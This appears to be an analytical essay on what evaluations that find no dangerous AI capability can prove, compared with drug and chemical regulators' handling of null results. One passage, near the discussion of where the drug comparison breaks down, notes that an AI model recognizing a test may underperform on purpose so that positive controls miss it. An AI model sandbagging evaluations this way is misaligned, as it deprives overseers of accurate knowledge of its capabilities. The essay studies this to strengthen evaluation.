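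They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a model is right at the threshold on ten unrelated capabilities and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 1 percent, each test would need 528 straight failures instead of 299. The Simes correction is less demanding because it ranks the results from strongest to weakest and holds only the strongest to the full Bonferroni standard.

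A developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it publishes ten separate claims of inability, but not if it will release the model only when all ten tests find no dangerous capability. In the second case, if the model is dangerous in even one area, the test for that area would have to miss the danger before the model could be released, so the risk of wrongly releasing it is at most 5 percent without any correction.

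Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

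### Similar tasks and effective sample size

All these sample sizes assume independent attempts, and real test suites rarely have them. Their writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the next. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The quotient is the effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the groups directly for formal reporting.

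The problem can be much worse for capability tests. Evaluators might give a model ten attempts at each of 30 hacking tasks and see it fail all 300. If the model either can or can't do a given task, repeating the task adds nothing, and the evaluators have only 30 independent results. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 9.5 percent, whereas applying the rule of three to 300 attempts would give 1 percent. Repeated attempts still help show whether the model might get lucky on one of these 30 tasks, but they are a poor substitute for new tasks when evaluators want to know what else it can do.

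Even 30 varied tasks support a claim about hacking in general only if they resemble other hacking tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when testers can extend a guarantee from some tasks to a whole family. They show that when a model has to work in several environments, the sample size needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

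### What a low success rate is worth to an attacker

If a model fails 300 independent attempts, evaluators can report with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below 1 percent. Even so, someone who makes 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 1 percent has a 99.996 percent chance (1 − 0.99^1000) of succeeding at least once.

The general relation is simple. If the true rate is at the upper bound after n failed tests, an attacker with N attempts succeeds with probability

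1 − 0.05^(N/n)

Suppose the evaluators saw no successes, and the true success rate is at the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did then has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes a tenth as many has a 26 percent chance. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the evaluators need about 298 times as many attempts as the attacker, or roughly 298,000 tests for 1,000 attacks. Few developers could run that many tests of a task that takes hours.

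This is a worst case, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback's warning about bounds applies, since the true rate may be zero. If we begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the attacker's chance after 300 failed tests is 77 percent. If we begin with even odds that the model can't do the task, and spread the rest of our belief evenly over the other rates, the same data put the attacker's chance at about 0.25 percent. The second answer is so low partly because we assumed that a capable model would probably succeed often, which is doubtful for a hard task. We can't determine the attacker's chance from 300 failures without some argument about how often a capable model would succeed.

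The danger also depends on how easily someone can repeat an attempt without being noticed and tell whether it worked. Someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software can run a thousand attempts in private and check automatically which one worked. A failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders, and a novice making a toxin may not be able to tell a good batch from a bad one.

When an attack has several stages, the risk also depends on whether the attacker has to start again after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a 2024 test in which Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini models on a task with four milestones. The testers started each model at the beginning of each milestone ten times, and every run failed. If the success rate p is the same and small at every milestone, the chance of completing all four within B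 attempts is about B × p⁴ when any failure sends the model back to the start. If the model keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)⁴/24, which grows far faster with B. From each model's 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate with 97.5 percent confidence that the chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if none does.

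These figures hold only if there is no other route to the goal and the success rate at each milestone never rises above the rate in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. If one hidden factor decides whether the model succeeds at everything or nothing, passing four hard milestones may be no harder than passing one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot check these assumptions, and cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues which found that milestone methods can underestimate success on the whole task.

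### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Many ordinary users create the same problem as one persistent attacker. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates by sampling many replies to the same prompts, then multiplies the rate by the expected number of queries to predict how many failures will occur. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million queries, yet a benchmark of 520 prompts would show no failures 95 percent of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that behavior developers never saw in testing will become prominent after release.

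One response is to measure how close a model came to the bad behavior on each query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculated the probability that a query would produce a particular harmful answer, such as a recipe for chlorine gas. A query may still have a small probability of producing the recipe even if all its sampled replies look safe. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test set, transformed each into −ln(−ln p), and plotted these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs, predicts a nearly straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability among many thousands of untried queries.

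Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time. They also found that the total risk over many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

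That is better than just recording a zero, but a tenfold difference can decide whether a model is below a threshold. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but a real attacker changes tactics after seeing what fails.

Newer methods try to find rare events with less sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, track a model's internal activity as it writes and sample more from partly written replies that seem to be heading toward the harmful result. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates. The score can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, and it stays finite even for an estimate of exactly zero.

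These probabilities are easier to estimate for a chemical recipe than for a long cyberattack. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability that a model would produce a specific sentence in a single pass through the model. For a 32-step attack in which each step depends on how the network responds, evaluators would generally have to run the attack many times to get a comparable estimate.

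## How drug regulators make a null result count

Drug companies also report that they looked for harm and found none. For some harms, regulators set a limit in advance, and the company has to show that any harm is smaller than that limit. A study too small to show this does not count in the company's favor.

### What thalidomide changed

People often trace this approach to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. By the usual estimate, more than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects because their mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better safety data.

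The scandal helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Since 1938, companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. The main change was that they now also had to show that it worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They also had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug before selling it, whereas previously an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

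The amendments that followed thalidomide did little to bring about adequately powered trials, because they set no sample size, no required power and no limit on the harm that a study could fail to rule out. Many trials were still too small years later. In 1978 Jennie Freiman and colleagues re-examined 71 trials that had found no benefit from a treatment, and 50 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of missing a 50 percent improvement.

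A larger trial would not necessarily have revealed the harm thalidomide does to unborn children. Estimates of the risk to a child start at about 20 percent if the mother took the drug during the sensitive weeks. At that rate, following 14 such pregnancies would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected child, and the limb defects are otherwise so rare that one or two cases would have stood out. A trial of any size in men and women who were not pregnant would have missed them. In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for testing drugs on pregnant animals. Such tests could still have missed the harm if they used rats, which are largely resistant to thalidomide, instead of a susceptible species such as rabbits.

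### How many patients, and for how long

In the 1990s, regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on minimum numbers of patients for testing new drugs. They did so through ICH, a body in which regulators and the drug industry write common technical guidelines. Their E1 guideline, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. A company should expect to give such a drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

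When no cases of a side effect are seen, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate. The table lists this bound and the chance of seeing at least one case at three possible true rates.

| Patients | 95% upper bound after no cases | Chance of a case if the rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
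| 1,500 | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |

E1 includes the 3 percent figure for the 100 patients who take the drug for a year. It also states that testing before approval is not expected to characterize side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Regulators thus accept that some rare harms will turn up only after a drug goes on sale.

Doctors may also see a case without recognizing that the drug caused it. If a drug causes an unusual kind of liver failure, one patient may be enough to reveal the problem. But if a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 10 in 1,000 patients to 15 in 1,000, a group of 1,500 will have about 22 heart attacks instead of 15. Without a large comparison group, doctors could easily attribute the difference to chance.

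The shorter periods assume that most side effects begin within the first few months. That seemed to be the case, but the guideline acknowledges that the information was incomplete. It calls for more patients or longer trials if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm. It also says that a drug with a small benefit, or a preventive drug for healthy people, might need more safety data. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how strongly regulators already suspect harm and on how much patients stand to gain.

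### The heart-rhythm study

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. The delay shows up on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval and can lead to torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that is sometimes fatal. Torsade is usually too rare to appear in trials before approval, so regulators use the QT interval as a proxy.

*The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (ICH guideline E14, 2005) introduced the "thorough QT study", in which researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers and compare it with a placebo. They take repeated ECGs, correct the QT interval for heart rate, and find the largest average difference between drug and placebo at any single time after dosing. The study is negative if the upper bound of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds.

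The limit is based on experience with earlier drugs, which do not appear to cause torsade if they lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less. ICH chose an upper bound of 10 milliseconds to give "reasonable assurance" that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds.

Suppose the largest average difference is 4 milliseconds and its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from sampling, is 2. The upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or 7.3 milliseconds, so the study is negative. If the standard error were 4, the upper bound would be 10.6 and the study would be positive, even though the best estimate would still be 4. A small, noisy study therefore makes it harder for a company's drug to pass, whereas it would make passing easier if the standard were only "no significant difference".

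A negative study is much stronger evidence against an effect of 10 milliseconds than against an effect of 5. With a standard error of 2 milliseconds and a single measurement time, a drug with a true effect of 10 would pass 5 percent of the time, but one with a true effect of 7 would pass about 44 percent of the time.

### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

The upper bound protects against random noise but not against mistakes that hide the effect. If volunteers skip doses or researchers take the ECGs at the wrong time, the measured difference will shrink toward zero, and the drug may pass because of the mistake.

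ICH therefore recommends a positive control, a treatment already known to lengthen the QT interval. The usual choice is the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the researchers cannot detect the control's effect, they have little reason to trust a finding that the new drug has no effect. ICH wants the control's effect to be about 5 milliseconds, close to the level that worries regulators. Even a poor study would detect a control that lengthened the interval by 50 milliseconds, so detecting it would be little evidence that the researchers could have detected a 5-millisecond effect.

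ICH's guideline E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial finds a difference, it had assay sensitivity. But if a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, either both drugs worked or neither did, perhaps because the patients were going to recover anyway. Depression trials often fail to distinguish even effective drugs from a placebo, so the second possibility is a real danger.

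One solution is to add a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo and the new drug matches the old one, the trial could evidently have detected it if the new drug didn't work. Without a placebo group, researchers have to argue that similar past trials reliably detected the old drug's effect, and show that they ran the new trial equally well. That argument is weaker because it depends on the new trial resembling the old ones in every way that matters.

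A positive control provides some evidence of the test's sensitivity, which the likelihood ratio depends on and which would otherwise be a guess. But that evidence covers only what the control and the new drug have in common. If moxifloxacin acts within hours and the new drug's harmful by-products build up over a week, a one-day study could detect moxifloxacin's effect and miss the new drug's. ICH therefore also wants dosing to last long enough for such effects to appear. Where it is safe, ICH wants the study to reach substantial multiples of the highest exposure expected in patients, because some people will take too much or take another drug that slows the new drug's breakdown.

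High doses can sometimes replace the positive control. Under a revision in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14* (2016), companies can use ECGs from early trials to model how the effect changes with the drug's concentration in the blood. They don't need a separate positive control if the concentrations were far enough above those that patients will reach, because an effect that is dangerous at normal doses should be much larger, and so easier to detect, at several times the dose.

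After a negative result, the company still monitors ECGs in its later trials, but it can usually use ordinary monitoring instead of an expanded program. Regulators may still want the expanded program if the drug belongs to a suspect class, laboratory and animal tests strongly suggest a QT effect, and nobody can explain why those tests disagree with the negative result.

### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

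The QT study measures a proxy, but in December 2008 the FDA began asking makers of type 2 diabetes drugs to put an upper bound on the cardiovascular harm itself. Until then, companies had won approval mainly by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar. Their trials were short and enrolled fairly healthy patients, so there were few heart attacks or strokes to compare. In the original trials, the FDA (2018) counted 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin.

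In 2007 a pooled analysis of dozens of trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack. Congress investigated, and many people accused the FDA of neglecting public safety, according to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016). In 2008, FDA advisers voted 14 to 2 to recommend that companies rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new drug that lowers blood sugar.

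The rule in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) uses a risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. The next step depends on the upper bound of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval.

- If it is not below 1.8, the company needs more evidence, such as a large safety trial, before applying for approval.
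- If it is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA may approve the drug, but the company will generally have to run a trial afterwards to bring the bound below 1.3.
- If it is below 1.3, the company generally does not need another heart trial.

The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 for the risk ratio would not be reassuring, even with an upper bound below 1.8. The 1.8 limit let patients have a promising drug while the larger trial continued. A drug that meets either limit may still carry more than a trivial risk. If 30 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a major event each year, a risk ratio of 1.3 would mean nine more patients having one.

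The limits determine how many events a trial needs. With two equal groups and a harmless drug, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√E, where E is the total number of events. For a 90 percent chance of getting the upper bound below a limit L, the trial needs

E = [2 × (1.96 + 1.28) / ln L]²

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. A semaglutide trial designed to meet the first limit was planned to run until at least 122 events had occurred. For the second, Hirshberg and Katz (2013) cite 600 to 700 events in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*. By the same approximation, alogliptin's original 18 events could have ruled out only a 2.5-fold increase in risk, even if they had split evenly between equal groups. Its later trial had 621 events, enough to rule out an increase of about 17 percent if they split evenly.

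Companies enrolled older and sicker patients to get that many events. This made the trials more sensitive, and these patients were likely to take the drugs. But most people with diabetes do not have heart disease, and some of the FDA's advisers later worried that the results might not apply to that majority.

### What the trials cost and found

At a 2018 meeting of FDA advisers, Robert Ratner of Georgetown University put the total at 26 cardiovascular outcomes trials for diabetes drugs, with more than 190,000 patients, according to Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). Jennifer Green of Duke University, who defended the trials, said a large one could cost more than $500 million. Regier and colleagues worried that the expense would drive companies out of diabetes research, and noted that Bristol-Myers Squibb had already left.

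By then, companies had completed eight trials under the rule, and none had found an increase in major heart events. Some found a benefit. Empagliflozin, for example, reduced major events by 14 percent and cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent. But a trial can give a strong null result for one harm while revealing another, and these trials also found possible harms that the limits did not cover: more hospital stays for heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations with canagliflozin.

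Rosiglitazone proved less worrying than the 2007 analysis had suggested, and the FDA lifted its restrictions on the drug. The advisers still voted, by a narrow 10 to 9, that drugmakers should have to rule out heart risk for every new diabetes drug, whether or not early trials raised concern. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records that most members wanted to replace the two-step limits. Many favored a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

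In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule and proposed a replacement. Its Federal Register notice (2020) cited the trials' failure to find any increased risk of heart events. The new draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. If there were a specific safety concern, the FDA would still ask for data on enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

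The new minimum is less demanding on heart risk. If 2 in 100 patients have a major event each year and the control group is equally large, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would mean about 160 events across both groups. Even if those events were split evenly between the groups, the upper bound would be about 1.36, which is above the old final limit.

The FDA had a good reason to relax the rule, since a run of clean trials should lower the estimated risk of the next drug. But most of its advisers thought nobody knew how these drugs affected the heart, and wanted regulators to consider each drug separately. The trials may also have been clean partly because the rule discouraged companies from pursuing drugs with bad early results. In trials of one such drug, muraglitazar, before the rule, 1.47 percent of patients taking it died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67 percent in the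 control groups.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug that lengthens the QT interval does so whether or not anyone is taking an ECG, but an AI model that recognizes a test may underperform on purpose. A positive control would not necessarily reveal this, because a second model that tried its best could show that the test works while the model under investigation was still holding back.

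Drug researchers can also recruit patients from the population that will take the drug. Their samples are often imperfect, but they can usually identify which kinds of patients were missing and study them later. AI evaluators have no comparable list of future attackers to sample from.

ICH could set its 5-millisecond threshold by looking at drugs that had caused torsade and drugs that had not. AI developers have no similar record of models that did and did not enable a catastrophe, so they have to set their thresholds on proxy tasks largely by expert judgment.

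## How chemical regulators treat tests that find no harm

Toxicologists usually can't test a chemical on people the way drug researchers do, because it would be unethical to feed anyone a suspected poison. Instead, they give it to rats or mice and estimate from the results how much a person could safely take in. That means extrapolating from one species to another, and usually from a high dose to a much lower one. They often start from a dose that had no apparent effect on the animals.

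### The dose with no observed effect

In an ordinary toxicity study, researchers give several groups of animals different doses, leave one group untreated, and look for harm. The highest dose at which they detect no harmful effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, typically 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A NOAEL of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day would give a limit for people of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day.

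The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) that a NOAEL can still cause harm. "No observed effect" generally means no statistically significant difference from the untreated group, and any study of limited size will miss some effects. If a dose harms none of 10 animals, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. (EPA gives 31 percent because it uses a two-sided interval.) Simulations and re-analyses of real studies have found that doses identified as NOAELs harm about 5 to 20 percent of animals on average, beyond the rate in untreated animals.

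Dividing the dose by 100 may still protect people when the study is weak. But regulators intended the two factors of 10 to cover differences between species and between people. If those factors also have to make up for a weak study, less protection is left for these differences.

The NOAEL also gives companies a reason to run weak studies. The fewer animals a study has, the larger an effect must be to reach statistical significance, so small studies tend to produce higher NOAELs and therefore looser exposure limits. Using fewer animals also costs the company less. Britain's official advisers on toxic chemicals, the Committee on Toxicity, note in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* that the method discourages larger and better studies.

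### The benchmark dose

In 1984 Kenny Crump proposed an alternative that reverses the incentive. Researchers choose a small but measurable response, such as damage in an extra 10 percent of animals. They fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and use it to estimate the dose that would produce this response, called the benchmark dose (BMD). Regulators base the limit on the lower end of the BMD's confidence interval, called the BMDL. A small study has a wide interval and so a low BMDL, which leads to a stricter limit.

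Suppose two laboratories test a chemical that damages the liver, one with 10 animals per group and the other with 50. Untreated animals never have this damage. Both laboratories find it in none of the animals given 50 milligrams per kilogram, 20 percent of those given 100, and 50 percent of those given 200. In the small study, 2 damaged livers out of 10 at the 100 milligram dose are not significantly more than 0 out of 10 (p = 0.24), so the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 100. In the large study, 10 out of 50 are significantly more than 0 out of 50 (p < 0.001), so the NOAEL is 50.

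Now suppose the probability of damage at dose d follows the curve

P(d) = 1 − e^(−b × d²)

where b measures how toxic the chemical is. The best-fitting b is 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ in both studies, because the proportions are the same. Setting P(d) to 10 percent and solving for the dose gives

BMD = √(0.105 / b) ≈ 78

The laboratories calculate the BMDL using the highest b compatible with their data at 95 percent confidence. This b is 3.08 × 10⁻⁵ for the small study and 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ for the large one.

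| Animals per group | NOAEL (mg/kg) | BMD (mg/kg) | BMDL (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 78 | 58 |
| 50 | 50 | 78 | 68 |

The small study doubles the NOAEL but lowers the BMDL by about 14 percent, so when regulators use the BMDL, a company that wants a looser limit has a reason to pay for more animals.

The example assumes that analysts know the shape of the curve, but they rarely do. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) deals with this by averaging over a set of curves. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommended a Bayesian version of this method, which also lets EFSA's analysts use the results of earlier studies. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) describes a small, poorly designed study in which the Bayesian estimates stayed stable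 while one of the older methods gave erratic ones.

The effect of the switch depends on the data. EPA describes a re-analysis of studies of harm to unborn animals, with about 20 litters per dose. When researchers measured the share of fetuses affected in each litter, the NOAEL was on average 0.7 times the BMDL for a 10 percent response, so the older method was somewhat more cautious. When they instead counted the litters with at least one affected fetus, a less rigorous analysis, the NOAEL was two to three times the BMDL.

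EFSA and EPA both prefer the benchmark dose to the NOAEL. EFSA's own scientists must follow its 2022 guidance, and EFSA strongly recommends it to companies that submit applications. EFSA has not called for a general review of older limits based on NOAELs, particularly where people's exposure is less than a tenth of the limit. EPA's guidance is not binding, and it allows the NOAEL when the data aren't suitable for fitting a curve.

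A study that finds no effect at any dose has no response to fit a curve to, and EPA wants to see at least a dose-related trend before anyone calculates a benchmark dose. Under the older method, the highest dose tested becomes the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The old incentive to run small studies therefore remains when a study finds no effect at all, unless regulators set a minimum size or ask for an upper bound on the effect at the top dose. A capability test with no successes has the same problem. If a model completes some steps of an attack, evaluators can at least estimate how its progress changes with more computing or better tools.

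### The two-year cancer study

For cancer studies, regulators do set a minimum size. The OECD's *Test No. 451 Carcinogenicity Studies*, an international test guideline, calls for at least three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with at least 50 animals of each sex. The study normally lasts 24 months, which is most of a rat's life. A full program tests rats and mice, so it takes at least 800 animals.

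Even so, the study is not very sensitive. If none of 50 animals gets a tumor, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, which would be a very high risk for something in food. Finding a statistically significant increase takes more than one tumor. If no control animals get tumors, at least 5 of the 50 treated animals must get them, and a chemical that gives tumors to 10 percent of animals will produce that many only 57 percent of the time. EPA therefore treats a 10 percent response as close to the limit of what most cancer studies can detect.

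Testing more animals would help, but not enough. Researchers would need about 30,000 animals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one tumor at a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the 1970s, US government scientists gave a known carcinogen to some 24,000 mice to try to measure a response of about 1 percent, which is 100 times that rate.

Toxicologists raise the dose to make rare harms easier to detect. If risk is proportional to dose, a chemical that causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 animals at the human dose will cause it in nearly 10 percent at 1,000 times that dose. The top dose in a cancer study is usually close to the maximum tolerated dose, the most that animals can take for two years without serious toxic effects other than cancer.

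The biochemists Bruce Ames and Lois Gold objected in 1990 that the near-toxic doses used in rodent tests can cause cancer in ways that ordinary exposure does not. These doses kill cells, the surviving cells divide to replace them, and each division is a chance for a mutation. They pointed out that about half of all chemicals tested at these doses caused tumors in rodents, including about half of the natural ones. Saccharin supports their case. Very high doses gave rats bladder tumors, but later research tied these to crystals that form in rat urine and not in human urine. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

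Defenders of high-dose testing reply that lower doses would make small studies almost useless. Joseph Haseman, a government statistician, estimated in 1985 that a set of feeding studies would have missed more than two-thirds of the cancer effects they found if the top dose had been half as high. When a tumor does appear, researchers can also investigate whether its cause applies to people, as they did with saccharin, but they have nothing to investigate if the dose was too low to produce one.

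The objection is a good reason to doubt some positive results, but it hardly weakens null ones. Suppose 50 animals get 1,000 times the human dose and none develops a tumor. The upper bound on risk at that dose is about 1 in 17. If risk is proportional to dose, the upper bound at the human dose is about 1 in 17,000. If the high dose causes extra tumors, as Ames and Gold feared, the true risk at low doses is even lower. AI evaluators use similar reasoning when they give a model more computing or training than an attacker could afford, but they have no equivalent of the proportional rule for turning the model's failure under those conditions into a numerical bound on risk.

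The calculation depends on the animals absorbing the larger dose and living long enough to show its effects. Above some dose, the gut may stop absorbing more of the chemical. Animals may also die from other toxic effects before a tumor can grow, so a US EPA test rule requires at least half of each group to survive to the end of the test for "a valid interpretation of negative results". The bound of 1 in 17,000 is also too low if the risk falls more slowly than the dose.

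### "Not found" and "not properly tested"

The US National Toxicology Program (NTP), which runs many of these studies, sorts its conclusions into five levels: clear evidence of cancer-causing activity, some evidence, equivocal evidence, no evidence, and inadequate study. "No evidence" means that a sound study found no increase in tumors attributable to the chemical. "Inadequate study" means that the study was too flawed to show whether the chemical had an effect, for instance because too many animals died early. An inadequate study therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

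The National Toxicology Program (NTP) judges each combination of species and sex separately, so it can find clear evidence that a chemical causes cancer in male rats and no evidence that it does in female mice. Outside scientists review the draft conclusions. The NTP also warns in its reports that a negative result does not necessarily mean that a chemical is not a carcinogen, because the study covers only a limited set of conditions. Regulators therefore still have to decide what a finding of "no evidence" in an experiment implies about the chemical.

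The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies the substances themselves. Group 1 substances cause cancer in people, Group 2A substances probably do, and Group 2B substances possibly do. Group 3 means "not classifiable". Until 2019 there was also a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Over decades, IARC evaluated about 1,000 substances and other agents. It put about 500 in Group 3 and only one in Group 4: caprolactam, which is used to make a type of nylon. In an NTP study, rats and mice ate caprolactam for two years and showed no increase in tumors. IARC mostly picks agents that someone already suspects, and it required a good deal of evidence before it would use Group 4, so the count doesn't mean that only one of the thousand was harmless. But it does show how rarely a cautious scientific body was willing to conclude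 that an agent was probably safe because tests had found no harm.

IARC dropped Group 4 in 2019, and caprolactam is now in Group 3 with hundreds of substances that nobody has studied well. Under IARC's current rules, when the evidence suggests that a Group 3 substance does not cause cancer, its experts may add a sentence describing the substance as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. Anyone who reads the full evaluation can then distinguish it from the poorly studied substances. But most people see only the group number, and a company that pays for excellent studies may end up with the same number as one that pays for none.

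### Who has to produce the evidence

These categories are useful only if someone runs the studies, and the law strongly influences whether anyone does. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. It had to submit any safety data it already had but did not have to run any tests. If EPA took no action in that time, the company could go ahead.

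EPA had to issue a formal rule before it could require tests. To do so, it generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people were exposed. EPA had difficulty showing a possible risk without the tests it wanted to require. Companies had little reason to help, because a test that found harm would give EPA grounds to act, while an untested chemical could usually stay on the market.

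The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA mostly had to estimate toxicity from chemicals with similar structures. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the reviews began, and EPA had since required testing for fewer than 200 of them. In 1998, EPA looked at about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for 7 percent and no basic data for 43 percent. So for many of these chemicals, there was no evidence of harm only because nobody had tested for it.

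Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA has had to reach a decision on each new chemical, and a company can't start production just because the deadline for that decision has passed. If EPA lacks the information to judge the risk, it has to restrict the chemical or keep it off the market until it has enough. It can also order tests without first showing that there may be a risk. EPA has used this power on existing chemicals, including some PFAS, the long-lasting compounds in nonstick and waterproof products. But Congress did not require a minimum set of tests for new chemicals, so EPA still often relies on estimates based on similar chemicals.

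The European Union had gone further in 2006 with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information, whether or not anyone suspects harm. Larger quantities require more information. The lowest level includes a test for mutations in bacteria, and a 90-day animal study is generally required from 100 tons. A two-year cancer study is not automatically required, even above 1,000 tons.

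REACH produced far more data than the 1976 law did. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, the last deadline for existing chemicals. A company can't legally sell a chemical without the required information, so it no longer benefits from ignorance, but it may still benefit from submitting a poor dossier. Companies can avoid some tests by arguing that a similar substance has already proved safe, and when the European Chemicals Agency checks dossiers, it often finds that these arguments are weak or that required information is missing. Putting the burden of proof on companies, as a safety case does for AI developers, therefore works only if someone competent checks what they submit.

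Testing requirements also have drawbacks, including the deaths of many animals. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee argues in its *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"* that the US approval process is so uncertain and expensive that it discourages companies from developing new chemicals. This is a fair worry when the new chemical would replace a more dangerous one. REACH's approach of requiring more testing for larger quantities is a reasonable compromise, although quantity is only a rough guide to danger.

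### The laws in 2026

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe considered major changes to chemical law in 2026 but postponed them. In January, House Republicans released a draft that would have sped up approvals and narrowed the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise about new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would also have changed the criteria for when EPA could regulate new and existing chemicals. A Senate draft followed in February. It focused on new chemicals and would not have significantly changed how EPA evaluates existing ones, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026).

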